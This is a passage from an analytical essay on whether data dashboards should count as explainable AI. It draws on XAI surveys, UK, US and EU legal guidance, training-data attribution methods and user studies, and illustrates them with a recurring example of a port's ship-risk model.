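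La Rosa and colleagues applied a narrower rule. They included only interactive systems that aim to explain a deep neural network's behaviour by showing what it has learned, why or how it produces a prediction, or which parts of the input most influence the prediction. They left out systems that only present or monitor performance, and systems that find faults in a network without connecting them to what it has learned, for instance by calling a model biased based on a metric alone. A dashboard with error rates for each group of loan applicants would not qualify. They kept 67 of the 196 papers they first gathered.

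All 67 systems therefore support some kind of explanation, though a system may support several:

| Kind of explanation | Question it addresses | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which inputs mattered to the prediction? | 40 |
| Learned features | What do parts of the network recognise? | 22 |
| Model behaviour | How does the model react in a given kind of situation? | 13 or 18 (the survey gives both) |
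| Counterfactuals | What would have to change for a different result? | 8 |
| Examples | Which cases are similar for the model? | 7 |

La Rosa and colleagues took four of these kinds from the existing literature and added "model behaviour" because they found it only in visual analytics systems. Such systems look for patterns across many inputs, outputs or internal activations. For example, one tool for game-playing programs groups similar sequences of moves and shows which features of the game mattered at each step, so that a user can reconstruct the program's strategy. Here visual analytics itself helps explain the model, as well as displaying the results of other methods.

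The strict rule still leaves some doubtful cases. La Rosa and colleagues allow systems that find examples by similarity between inputs, as well as by similarity inside the network. Examples chosen by the inputs alone are a data display, like the panel of past ships with records similar to Cedar's. Another doubtful case is Blocks, which lets users analyse a classifier's errors. According to the survey, its display needs only the classification results and the sample data, which would make it an output display in the sense used here. But the survey also lists Blocks among the systems that show what neurons have learned.

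Most of the 67 systems are for people who build or train networks. Only ten are for end users, such as clinicians, who know little or nothing about deep learning, and all ten use feature attribution. In 37 systems, users can browse data, layers and explanations but can't edit an input or the model. An officer using such a system could not repeat her experiment with Cedar's silence and would depend on the explanations its designers provided.

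The 2025 review by Cappuccio and colleagues covers interfaces that present explanations. Each publication had to include a user study and an explanation algorithm, and its study had to use an AI model or at least be designed with one in mind. The last criterion allows "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden person plays the part of the software. These studies can show how people respond to an explanation, but there may be no working model for the explanation to represent faithfully. The researchers selected 146 publications from 7,084 search results. The most common explanation methods were feature importance (32), counterfactuals (28) and Shapley values (27).

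| Survey | Main condition for inclusion | Size | Works with an explanation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, to 2023 | A visualisation that supports trust in machine learning | 542 techniques | No category for this; 314 aim at understanding or explanation |
| La Rosa and colleagues | An interactive system that explains a deep network | 67 systems | All, by the inclusion rule |
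| Cappuccio and colleagues | A user study and an explanation algorithm | 146 publications | All, by the inclusion rule |

The surveys' sizes are not directly comparable, because only the one by La Rosa and colleagues is limited to deep learning. Even so, the two surveys with "explanation" or "explainable" in their titles both require an explanation of a model, while the one with "trust" in its title gives data separate categories.

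### Analytic explanation as a format

Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, came closer to naming data exploration as a kind of explanation. They reviewed 226 papers from machine learning, visualisation and human-computer interaction, and listed *analytic explanation* alongside visual and verbal explanations. They described it as an approach to "view and explore the data and the machine learning models representations", commonly using numerical measures and data visualisations.

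This phrase could cover almost everything on a dashboard, but it comes from a passage on how to explain, which deals with formats. A separate passage on what to explain lists six types of explanation, and each is about a model:

- how the model works as a whole
- why it made a prediction
- why it did not make another
- what it would do if the data or its parameters changed
- how to obtain a different output
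- which other cases it treats alike

Mohseni and colleagues also say that every machine-learning explanation aims to reveal something new about the underlying system. On their account, an explanation can take the form of a scatter plot, just as it can take the form of a sentence. But a scatter plot of ships doesn't explain a risk model merely because it has a form that explanations can take, any more than a sentence about shipping does.

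Other parts of the survey do not clearly separate explaining data from explaining models. It classifies the papers by type of explanation, with values such as graphical, textual and "data visualization". It also defines a group of users called *data experts*, who know a subject or data analysis well but not the technical details of machine learning, and who often use visual analytics to gain insights from data. But the design goals it lists for this group are to inspect models and to tune or select them. A port analyst who wants to know when fishing boats arrive fits the group by occupation but has neither of these goals.

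One of their examples shows how close the two activities can be. EventAction, a system that recommends sequences of actions, lets users choose records that share certain attributes with the case at hand. In a program that made no recommendations, this would only filter the data. In EventAction it also determines the basis for a recommendation, so a user who chooses the records knows something about where the recommendation came from.

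### Guidance and legal duties

Survey authors often cite the law as a reason for their work. Mohseni and colleagues write that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) established a legal right to explanations. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues argue that the GDPR arguably makes it mandatory to understand and trust machine-learning models, because it entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. That entitlement says nothing about trust, and it is much narrower than a scheme with five levels. Official texts differ considerably in what they ask for:

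| Text | What the information is about | Could a data display satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| UK guidance, "data explanation" | The data behind a decision | Largely, if it shows which data the system used |
| UK guidance, "rationale explanation" | The reasons for the decision | No |
| NIST, explanation accuracy | The system's reasons or process | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | The quality of the datasets | It could help with the checks, but the article does not require a display |
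| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The system and its outputs, with data where appropriate | Only the part about data |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The decision and the AI system's role in it | No |
| GDPR, Article 15, after case C-203/22 | How an automated process used a person's data | No |

The UK guidance *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020) gives the clearest official support for explaining data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, published it with the Alan Turing Institute. It describes six types of explanation. A *rationale explanation* gives the reasons for a decision in plain language. A *data explanation* covers what data went into the decision and how, and what data the developers used to train and test the model. The other four deal with responsibility, fairness, safety and performance, and impact.

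If a bank refuses a loan, a data explanation might list the applicant's income, existing debts and payment history, name the source of each and describe the past borrowers in the training set. A dashboard could show much of this, and a provenance record would supply the sources. But a copy of everything the bank holds on the applicant would not be enough, because the model may not receive all of it. To say which data went into the decision, the bank has to know at least which inputs the model takes. The applicant would then know what the bank considered but not why it refused, which the guidance covers under the rationale explanation. The guidance presents the types of explanation as complementary, so a data explanation is only one part of explaining an AI-assisted decision.

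The guidance is not a statutory code. After the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025 and changed the UK's rules on automated decisions, the ICO marked the guidance as under review and subject to change.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. The first principle is that a system should supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. The others are that the explanation should be meaningful to its audience, that it should accurately reflect the reason for the output or the system's process, and that the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has sufficient confidence in its output.

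A data display might meet NIST's first principle, which does not require an explanation to be correct. Suppose the port's software attaches the note "silent for 11 hours" to Cedar's red mark. The note is evidence of a kind, easy to understand, and true of the ship. It happens to give the right reason for the mark if Model A is running, but if Model B is running, the mark has nothing to do with silence and the note fails the principle of explanation accuracy. The authority has to compare the note with the model to know whether it meets that principle. NIST's principles are voluntary, and all of them concern the system and its outputs.

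The EU AI Act covers data and explanation in separate articles. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their training, validation and testing data properly. They must consider where the data came from, look for possible biases and gaps, and ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Charts would help a bank's supplier notice that its training set contains few applicants under 25, but the supplier would still need suitable data and sound procedures to comply.

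Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, the Act's term for the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its capacity to provide information that helps to explain the output. They must also describe the input or training data where appropriate. A data display could provide that description. The article does not prescribe an explanation method, so a supplier has some freedom in how to make output interpretable, but information about the data alone would not cover the system.

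Article 86 lets individuals ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on output from certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. A list of her data does not describe the system's role, and a faithful account of the model may also be insufficient. For example, if a loan officer refused an application partly because of a risk score and partly because of a missing document, SHAP values for the score would not account for the missing document.

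These provisions do not all start at once. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for most duties on high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties, which include Articles 10 and 13. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which was originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. It is therefore uncertain how far anyone can rely on it before the other duties apply.

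The GDPR already applies, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what it requires in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. She asked for meaningful information about the logic involved, which Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to receive in such cases.

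The Court held that the company responsible for the assessment must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the company claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must submit them to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

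The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. An example is the statement that Taylor would have obtained the loan with $10,000 more in income and two fewer credit cards. A company can support that statement only by rerunning the model or reasoning from its rules. A display of Taylor's recorded income and credit cards would not contain that information, though it would help satisfy a separate right in the same article to a copy of one's data.

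## Arguments and evidence on counting dashboards as explainable AI

People who count dashboards as explainable AI can accept that Taylor's records alone do not explain the refusal and still have a case, because they usually argue from what users need. An officer on watch must be able to follow an explanation, and she may find a good map easier to follow than an account of a neural network.

### Explanations that people can follow

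*Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Andrienko, Andrienko and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model can be explainable in theory without anyone understanding it. Its examples are models that researchers usually consider easy to read. A person can follow any single branch of yes-or-no tests in a decision tree, but nobody can take in a whole tree with hundreds of nodes. Even a short rule may be obscure. An expert may know what each of three measurements means and that a rule combining them is accurate, but not why it works.

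They propose visual analytics as a remedy. An explanation method would first produce many detailed explanations. An analyst would then use interactive displays to sort these into groups that make sense to people in her field, and the software would learn to sort further explanations the same way. At the port, she might group explanations that mention long silences near fishing grounds under "hiding a fishing spot", and officers would see that phrase instead of a list of numbers.

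In this plan, the display makes explanations of a model easier to understand, which is no reason to count a display without such explanations as explainable AI. Andrienko and colleagues note that experiments with different inputs or parameters "do not explain the internal logic of the models", and that most visual analytics research on XAI has served model developers rather than experts in other fields. When they wrote their position paper, researchers had not yet developed methods for building explanations from an expert's own concepts.

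User studies support the premise that presentation matters. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared several common charts of model explanations, including two kinds of SHAP plot and a LIME chart, on the same seven loan recommendations. The models were biased, and the better people understood the charts, the lower their trust. Lower trust is a good result for an applicant facing a biased model, so measuring only trust would have made the less understood charts look better.

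In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what the GDPR requires of explanations, experts disagreed about SHAP plots. One thought the plots made the model understandable, while two called them potentially misleading. Participants also found the graphics confusing, and one preferred written text. A clearer chart might have satisfied them, but clarity alone doesn't make a chart an explanation of a model, since a chart of ship arrivals can be clear without being about a model. Hoque and colleagues list understandability separately from explainability, and two of the seven experts they interviewed pointed out that users also have to understand the explanations they receive.

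### Training data as an explanation of the model

A second argument is that displaying a model's training data helps to explain the model, because the model learns from those data. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) uses the term *data-centric explanation* for methods that analyse patterns in the training data to justify a model's predictions.

A very small model is enough to test the argument. It is trained on the numbers 2, 4 and 9 and always predicts their mean, 5. If someone removes the 9 and retrains the model, it predicts 3. The table adds two other models with the same training data.

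| The model predicts the | All data | Without 2 | Without 4 | Without 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Median | 4 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Maximum | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

A histogram of the data is the same for all three models. It shows that 9 is far from the other numbers, but not how 9 affects the prediction. Removing 9 lowers the prediction by 2 for the mean, 1 for the median and 5 for the maximum. For the median, the most influential number is 2, because removing it raises the prediction by 2.5. A reader can work out these effects from the histogram only if she already knows how the model makes its prediction.

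*Training-data attribution* methods measure or estimate these effects. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats attribution to training data as one of three ways to explain an output, alongside attribution to input features and to the model's internal parts. Cedar's score might depend on its long silence, on a few earlier ships in the training set, and on a particular group of neurons, and all three dependencies would be facts about the model.

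The simplest method is *leave-one-out*, which removes one record, retrains the model and measures the difference. It needs a new training run for every record, and it misses records that have an effect only when removed together. If the training data were 2, 4, 9 and 9 and the model predicted the maximum, removing either 9 would change nothing, but removing both would lower the prediction from 9 to 4. Data Shapley avoids this problem by averaging a record's effect over all subsets of the data, but the number of subsets doubles with each additional record.

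Researchers therefore often estimate the effect without retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use the *influence function*, which measures how the output responds to a small change in the weight of one record during training. Each record normally has a weight of 1, and a weight of 0 removes it. For the model that predicts the mean:

prediction = (2*w*<sub>1</sub> + 4*w*<sub>2</sub> + 9*w*<sub>3</sub>) / (*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>)

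rate of change with *w*<sub>3</sub>, when all weights are 1 = (9 − 5) / 3 = 4/3

estimated prediction without the 9 = 5 − 4/3 ≈ 3.67

The correct answer is 3. The estimate is too high because it assumes that the prediction changes at a constant rate as the weight falls to 0. With thousands of numbers, removing one would hardly change the mean, and the estimate would be almost exact.

For a neural network, the calculation has to follow the weight's effect through every step of training. Ilyas and Engstrom found a way to do this exactly. To test it, they repeatedly removed a random 1% of the images used to train a classifier of small photographs. Their estimates of the classifier's error had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual error after retraining, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. On the language model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than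 guessing. Attributions for large networks therefore deserve some scepticism unless researchers have checked them against retraining.

These methods need the learning algorithm as well as the data, and a histogram does not show the algorithm. As Ilyas and Engstrom point out, the same training data can lead to different models. This can happen even with the same algorithm, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the records in random order. If a bank published its entire training set, nobody could tell from it which of the possible models the bank was using.

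Information about training data can still help people decide how far to trust a system. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Investigating Explanations that Target Training Data*, showed 27 participants descriptions of imaginary AI systems, with questions and answers about how the developers collected the training data, whom it covered and what problems it had. Participants trusted a system more and thought it fairer when its training data was balanced and free of errors. Almost all found the information easy to understand.

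This response was sensible, since faulty data are a reason to expect a faulty model. But participants learned how good the systems were likely to be without learning what their outputs depended on. Some noticed this and asked which factors were behind the decisions, particularly so they could judge fairness. The systems were also fictional, so the study could not test whether anyone had understood a real model.

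### Evidence for a decision

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that decision-makers need evidence for and against the possibilities they are considering, rather than a recommendation and a defence of it. He calls software that provides this evidence *evaluative AI*. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories. The software highlights the three most likely and leaves the choice to her. If she considers basal cell carcinoma, it lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against.

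Miller says explicitly that this changes what needs explaining, from the AI's diagnosis in ordinary XAI to the patient's symptoms in evaluative AI. The explanation is therefore about the phenomenon, as it is for an analyst using a fusion interface.

He has some evidence that this would help. In several experiments he cites, explanations did not stop people from accepting wrong recommendations, and in some cases made them more likely to do so. He also cites 2013 work by Pfaff and colleagues in which visual analytics helped people explore their options and make faster, more accurate decisions. This directly supports using dashboards to aid decision-making, whether or not they count as explainable AI.

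Miller nevertheless considers evaluative AI a form of XAI, partly because it needs an underlying model and because methods such as feature importance can supply its evidence. Those reasons don't apply to a screen that shows only a patient's records. One of his six criteria for good decision support is that people should understand how and why a tool works and when it fails. For example, a doctor told that itching counts against a carcinoma has reason to ask how the software reached that conclusion.

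Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of evaluative AI. They measured evidence by its *weight of evidence*, which compares how likely a feature *x* is if a hypothesis *h* is true with how likely it is otherwise:

weight of evidence = log [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)]

Suppose 60% of smuggling ships go silent for long periods, compared with 20% of other ships. The weight of a long silence as evidence of smuggling is log 3, or about 1.1. If one ship in ten is a smuggler, the odds before considering the silence are 1 to 9. The silence triples them to 3 to 9, which raises the probability from 10% to 25%.

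The 1.1 would be a fact about ships if a clerk took the two percentages from inspection records, but a fact about a classifier if the classifier estimated them. The officer would see the same bar either way. In the experiment, the evidence came from a classifier and the total evidence determined the classifier's prediction, so the participants were looking at a model explanation.

The 302 participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. All saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. The first group also saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. The second saw that evidence but not the recommendation, and the third saw the evidence for and against all three prices.

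| | Recommendation with its evidence | Evidence only | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The Brier score measures how far people's stated confidence was from the truth. The third group scored significantly better than the others and took no longer.

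This result depends on how Le and colleagues chose the houses, which was so that the model would be wrong about half of them. If the model had been right nine times out of ten and people had behaved the same, the group with recommendations would have judged at least 74% of the houses correctly, just by following the model when it was right. The group with evidence on all three prices would have judged at most 73% correctly, even if it had been right every time it disagreed with a wrong prediction. People might treat a better model differently, however.

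The experiment also can't show that the evidence was more useful than the data, because no group saw only the six facts. In a smaller experiment, 95 other participants explained their choices. The correct price for one house was high, but the evidence pointed clearly to medium, and everyone who saw the evidence on all three prices chose medium. They would have needed some way to check the classifier to discover the mistake.

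*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies evaluative AI in a tool that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses, based on concepts it detects in the image. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that the approach takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. Miller recommends evaluative AI mainly for important decisions that people have time to consider.

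### A useful answer to another question

Critics of the wide label object that data displays don't explain what XAI is meant to explain. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) provides an example. The researchers simulated a dataset, assigned its cases to three classes by rules of their own, and trained a decision tree, a neural network and an XGBoost model (a collection of decision trees). A plot of the raw data showed no meaningful groups, but the SHAP values formed groups that differed between the models. The decision tree's SHAP values formed four main groups, two of them for the same class. All three models used the same data, so a plot of that data could not have shown how the models differed.

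A defender can reply that users often want the answer a data display gives. An officer deciding whether to board the ship Cedar wants to know about the ship, so its track may help her more than a list of SHAP values. That is a good reason to show her the track, but it doesn't make the track explainable AI, because a tide table might help her too and isn't explainable AI.

The objection is stronger when the display makes people trust a model that nobody has examined. If every red ship on the map comes with a detailed track and a full record, an officer may come to believe that the red marks are as well founded as the tracks and records. Miller cites studies in which people felt they understood explanations and became overconfident, even when the explanations contained no useful information. Those studies used explanations rather than data displays, so it is plausible but unproven that a good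 map has the same effect.

A display may reveal little about what produced it. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with another company's proprietary model during the California wildfires of 2018. A map coloured by the model's output could look the same as one coloured by the official index. Someone deciding whether to go outdoors would need to know that the source had changed and how well the new model worked in heavy smoke.

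Supporters of the wide label can answer that model explanations also give false assurance. Rudin (2018) goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that explaining *black boxes*, models too complicated for people to follow or kept secret by their owners, is likely to perpetuate bad practice. For high-stakes decisions, she wants models that people can interpret directly.

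Her objection applies to approximations such as the surrogate behind the feature importance panel in Microsoft's dashboard. If a simple surrogate agreed with a bank's model on every possible applicant, the bank could use the surrogate instead of the model. A surrogate that agrees on 95% of applicants gets the model's result wrong for 50 in every 1,000, and its reasons may be wrong for some of the other 950. Calling it "the explanation" hides those errors.

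But this is a reason to be stricter about model explanations, not a reason to include data displays. An analyst can compare the surrogate with the model and report how often they disagree, but can't do the same with a chart of applicants' ages, because the chart does not describe the model.

The interpretable models Rudin recommends may also need a good display. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, reject the division of models into interpretable ones and black boxes. They point out that even a linear model or a decision tree becomes hard to analyse with as few as ten parameters, and that many real models have hundreds or thousands. A display that helps people navigate the actual parameters of such a model would explain the model without approximating it.

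### Claims of explainability that are hard to test

A broad definition of "explainable AI" lets a seller choose the easiest way to meet the claim. Suppose a company sells a port authority a dashboard with "explainable AI". If the term means explaining the risk model, the authority can edit a ship's record, rerun the model and check whether it responds as the dashboard indicates. If the term also covers charts of shipping, the company can meet the claim with accurate charts, even if its explanation of the model is wrong.

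Biecek and Samek think the field needs several kinds of test because it has several goals. They distinguish two cultures. BLUE XAI is for customers, patients and other people affected by AI. It is concerned with responsibility, law, trust and ethics, and its explanations should be simple. RED XAI is for developers and researchers who study data and explore and debug models. Its explanations can be complicated, but they should be faithful and help the reader act.

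Biecek and Samek's scheme identifies who a display is for, but not whether it explains data or a model. They include research on data in RED XAI, and want its explanations to be faithful "to model and data". A developer who uses a histogram to find mislabelled records is therefore doing RED work, even though the histogram does not explain her model.

Biecek and Samek also deny that every new method needs a user study. A bank's customers may never see a tool that developers use to debug a model, so their opinion of it matters little. Tests with inexperienced medical students may give a false picture of how radiologists would use a method. Biecek and Samek would instead judge a method by whether it measurably benefits its intended users. That is a reasonable standard of usefulness, but a benefit does not show that a display has explained a model. A chart of past arrivals might help an officer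 find more smugglers without showing her anything about the risk model.

Claims that people will understand a system are hard to support without testing it with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* that such tests are very rare. They found 18,254 papers on XAI in the Scopus database, searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment", and read the 253 papers that matched. Of those, 128 had tested the method with people, or 0.7% of all the XAI papers they found.

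The true share is probably higher, because Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers. Their search phrases combined words such as "user" and "human" with "experiment", "test", "evaluation" and similar terms, but not with "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study with 30 participants" would not have been among the 253. Cappuccio and colleagues, who searched differently, found 146 publications with both a user study and an explanation algorithm. Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 papers in which about one in five had evaluated a method with users. Their title is therefore too strong, but a share of one in five would still leave most claims about users untested.

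The quality of the tests is also a problem. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. In many papers, the researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable. A user could honestly answer yes about a clear chart of shipping, but that would not show whether she understood the model.

### Experiments with data and model dashboards

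In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) came close to testing the distinction directly. They built three dashboards for a model that predicts diabetes. The data dashboard showed summaries, distributions and quality problems in the training data. The model dashboard showed SHAP importance scores and decision rules from a surrogate. The third dashboard combined the other two. All three showed the model's overall accuracy.

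The 70 participants, most of them under 30, had experience caring for diabetes patients. They had 15 minutes to make the model more accurate by changing its training data, for example by excluding patients with implausible values. Afterwards they answered questions about the system and rated their understanding and trust.

The 18 people with the combined dashboard achieved significantly higher accuracy than either other group, but also found the task more demanding. The 25 people with the data dashboard and the 27 with the model dashboard did not differ significantly in accuracy. The three groups did not differ significantly in understanding or trust. A study with groups of this size could easily miss a moderate difference, so these results do not show that the data and model dashboards are equally good.

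The paper reports that 59.25% of the data group improved the model, compared with 40% of the model group. These percentages match 16 of 27 people and 10 of 25, but the data group had 25 people and the model group had 27, so the two figures may be swapped. They are weak evidence for either dashboard until someone checks them.

The combined dashboard's advantage also calls for some caution. That dashboard gave people more information, so the benefit may not have come from combining data with a model explanation. The researchers also excluded 22 of the original 92 participants because they had not finished the tasks or the questions. If the three groups started at similar sizes, the combined dashboard group lost the most people, and those who remained may have been more persistent.

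In interviews with 30 other healthcare workers, 16 said the model explanations alone were insufficient or gave them nothing to act on, and 14 said the data explanations helped them understand the system after they had changed it. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that data-centric explanations improved understanding of such changes, but the questionnaires in the larger study did not confirm this. The task may also have favoured the data dashboard, since people repairing a training set need to see what is in it. An officer contesting Cedar's score would have a different task.

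More recent experiments have not settled the matter:

- *ContextualSHAP* (2025) describes an earlier study by the same researchers. People who saw only the input data and the classification had the lowest comprehension scores. Those who saw LIME or SHAP charts did better, and adding a summary by ChatGPT improved comprehension significantly. A bare record is a much poorer display than an interactive dashboard, however, and the paper treats understandability as a matter of each user's perception.
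- *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave 20 people the same three kinds of model explanation, either one after another or all together. Neither group had a data display in their place.
- *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* put both kinds of explanation in one dashboard, so it cannot separate their effects.

These three don't test whether people can say what a model depends on after using a good data display. A direct experiment could use Models A and B from the harbour example. One group would explore the five ships' records, and another would see a faithful explanation of whichever model was running. Both would then predict what happens to Cedar's mark if its silence falls to two hours. Since the records are the same for both models, the first group should do no better than chance, however well it understands the ships. Researchers could also ask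 people how confident they were, to see whether exploring the records gives them false confidence.

### Three ways to use the label

One option is to keep the wide label. It fits surveys and guidance that already include data, and it lets developers look for all these tools in one place. The experiment with the diabetes model also gives some reason to offer data displays and model explanations together. But a buyer who reads "explainable AI" learns very little about what the product explains.

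Another option is to reserve the label "explainable AI" for explanations of models. A buyer could then test whether a tool qualifies by replacing the model and checking whether the explanation changes. A tool that attributes a model's predictions to its training data would qualify, but a histogram of the data would not. Even a narrow label can mislead if people apply it to a whole dashboard because of one SHAP panel. Users also can't tell from the label whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

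The third option is to require that each panel be labeled with what it explains. The table shows how panels at the port would be treated under each option, assuming a surrogate model that agrees with the risk model on 95% of ships.

| Panel | Wide label | Models only | Named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of silent periods | XAI | Not XAI | "Shows ships' records. Does not use the risk model." |
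| Red marks | XAI, as part of the dashboard | Not XAI | "Shows the risk model's output, without reasons." |
| SHAP bars from a surrogate | XAI | XAI | "Explains a surrogate that agrees with the risk model on 95% of ships." |
| Training ships with the most effect on Cedar's score | XAI | XAI | "Estimates how the risk model would change without these ships." |
| Rerun with an edited record | XAI | XAI | "Shows how the risk model responds to one change." |

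Named objects are more useful than the other two options because an officer can tell from them which questions a panel can answer. They also don't require everyone to agree on a definition of XAI. Microsoft's overview of its dashboard already labels the causal and counterfactual panels in much this way.

However, the authority has to write these labels and keep them up to date, and officers may not read them. A label can also be wrong, so someone has to test it, for instance by running the panel with a different model and checking whether the panel changes as the label implies. None of the user studies described above tested whether such labels prevent mistakes.

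Some displays will need more than one label because people use them for different purposes. Laura's plot, for example, would need one label for an auditor and another, with its margin of error, for someone studying school students.
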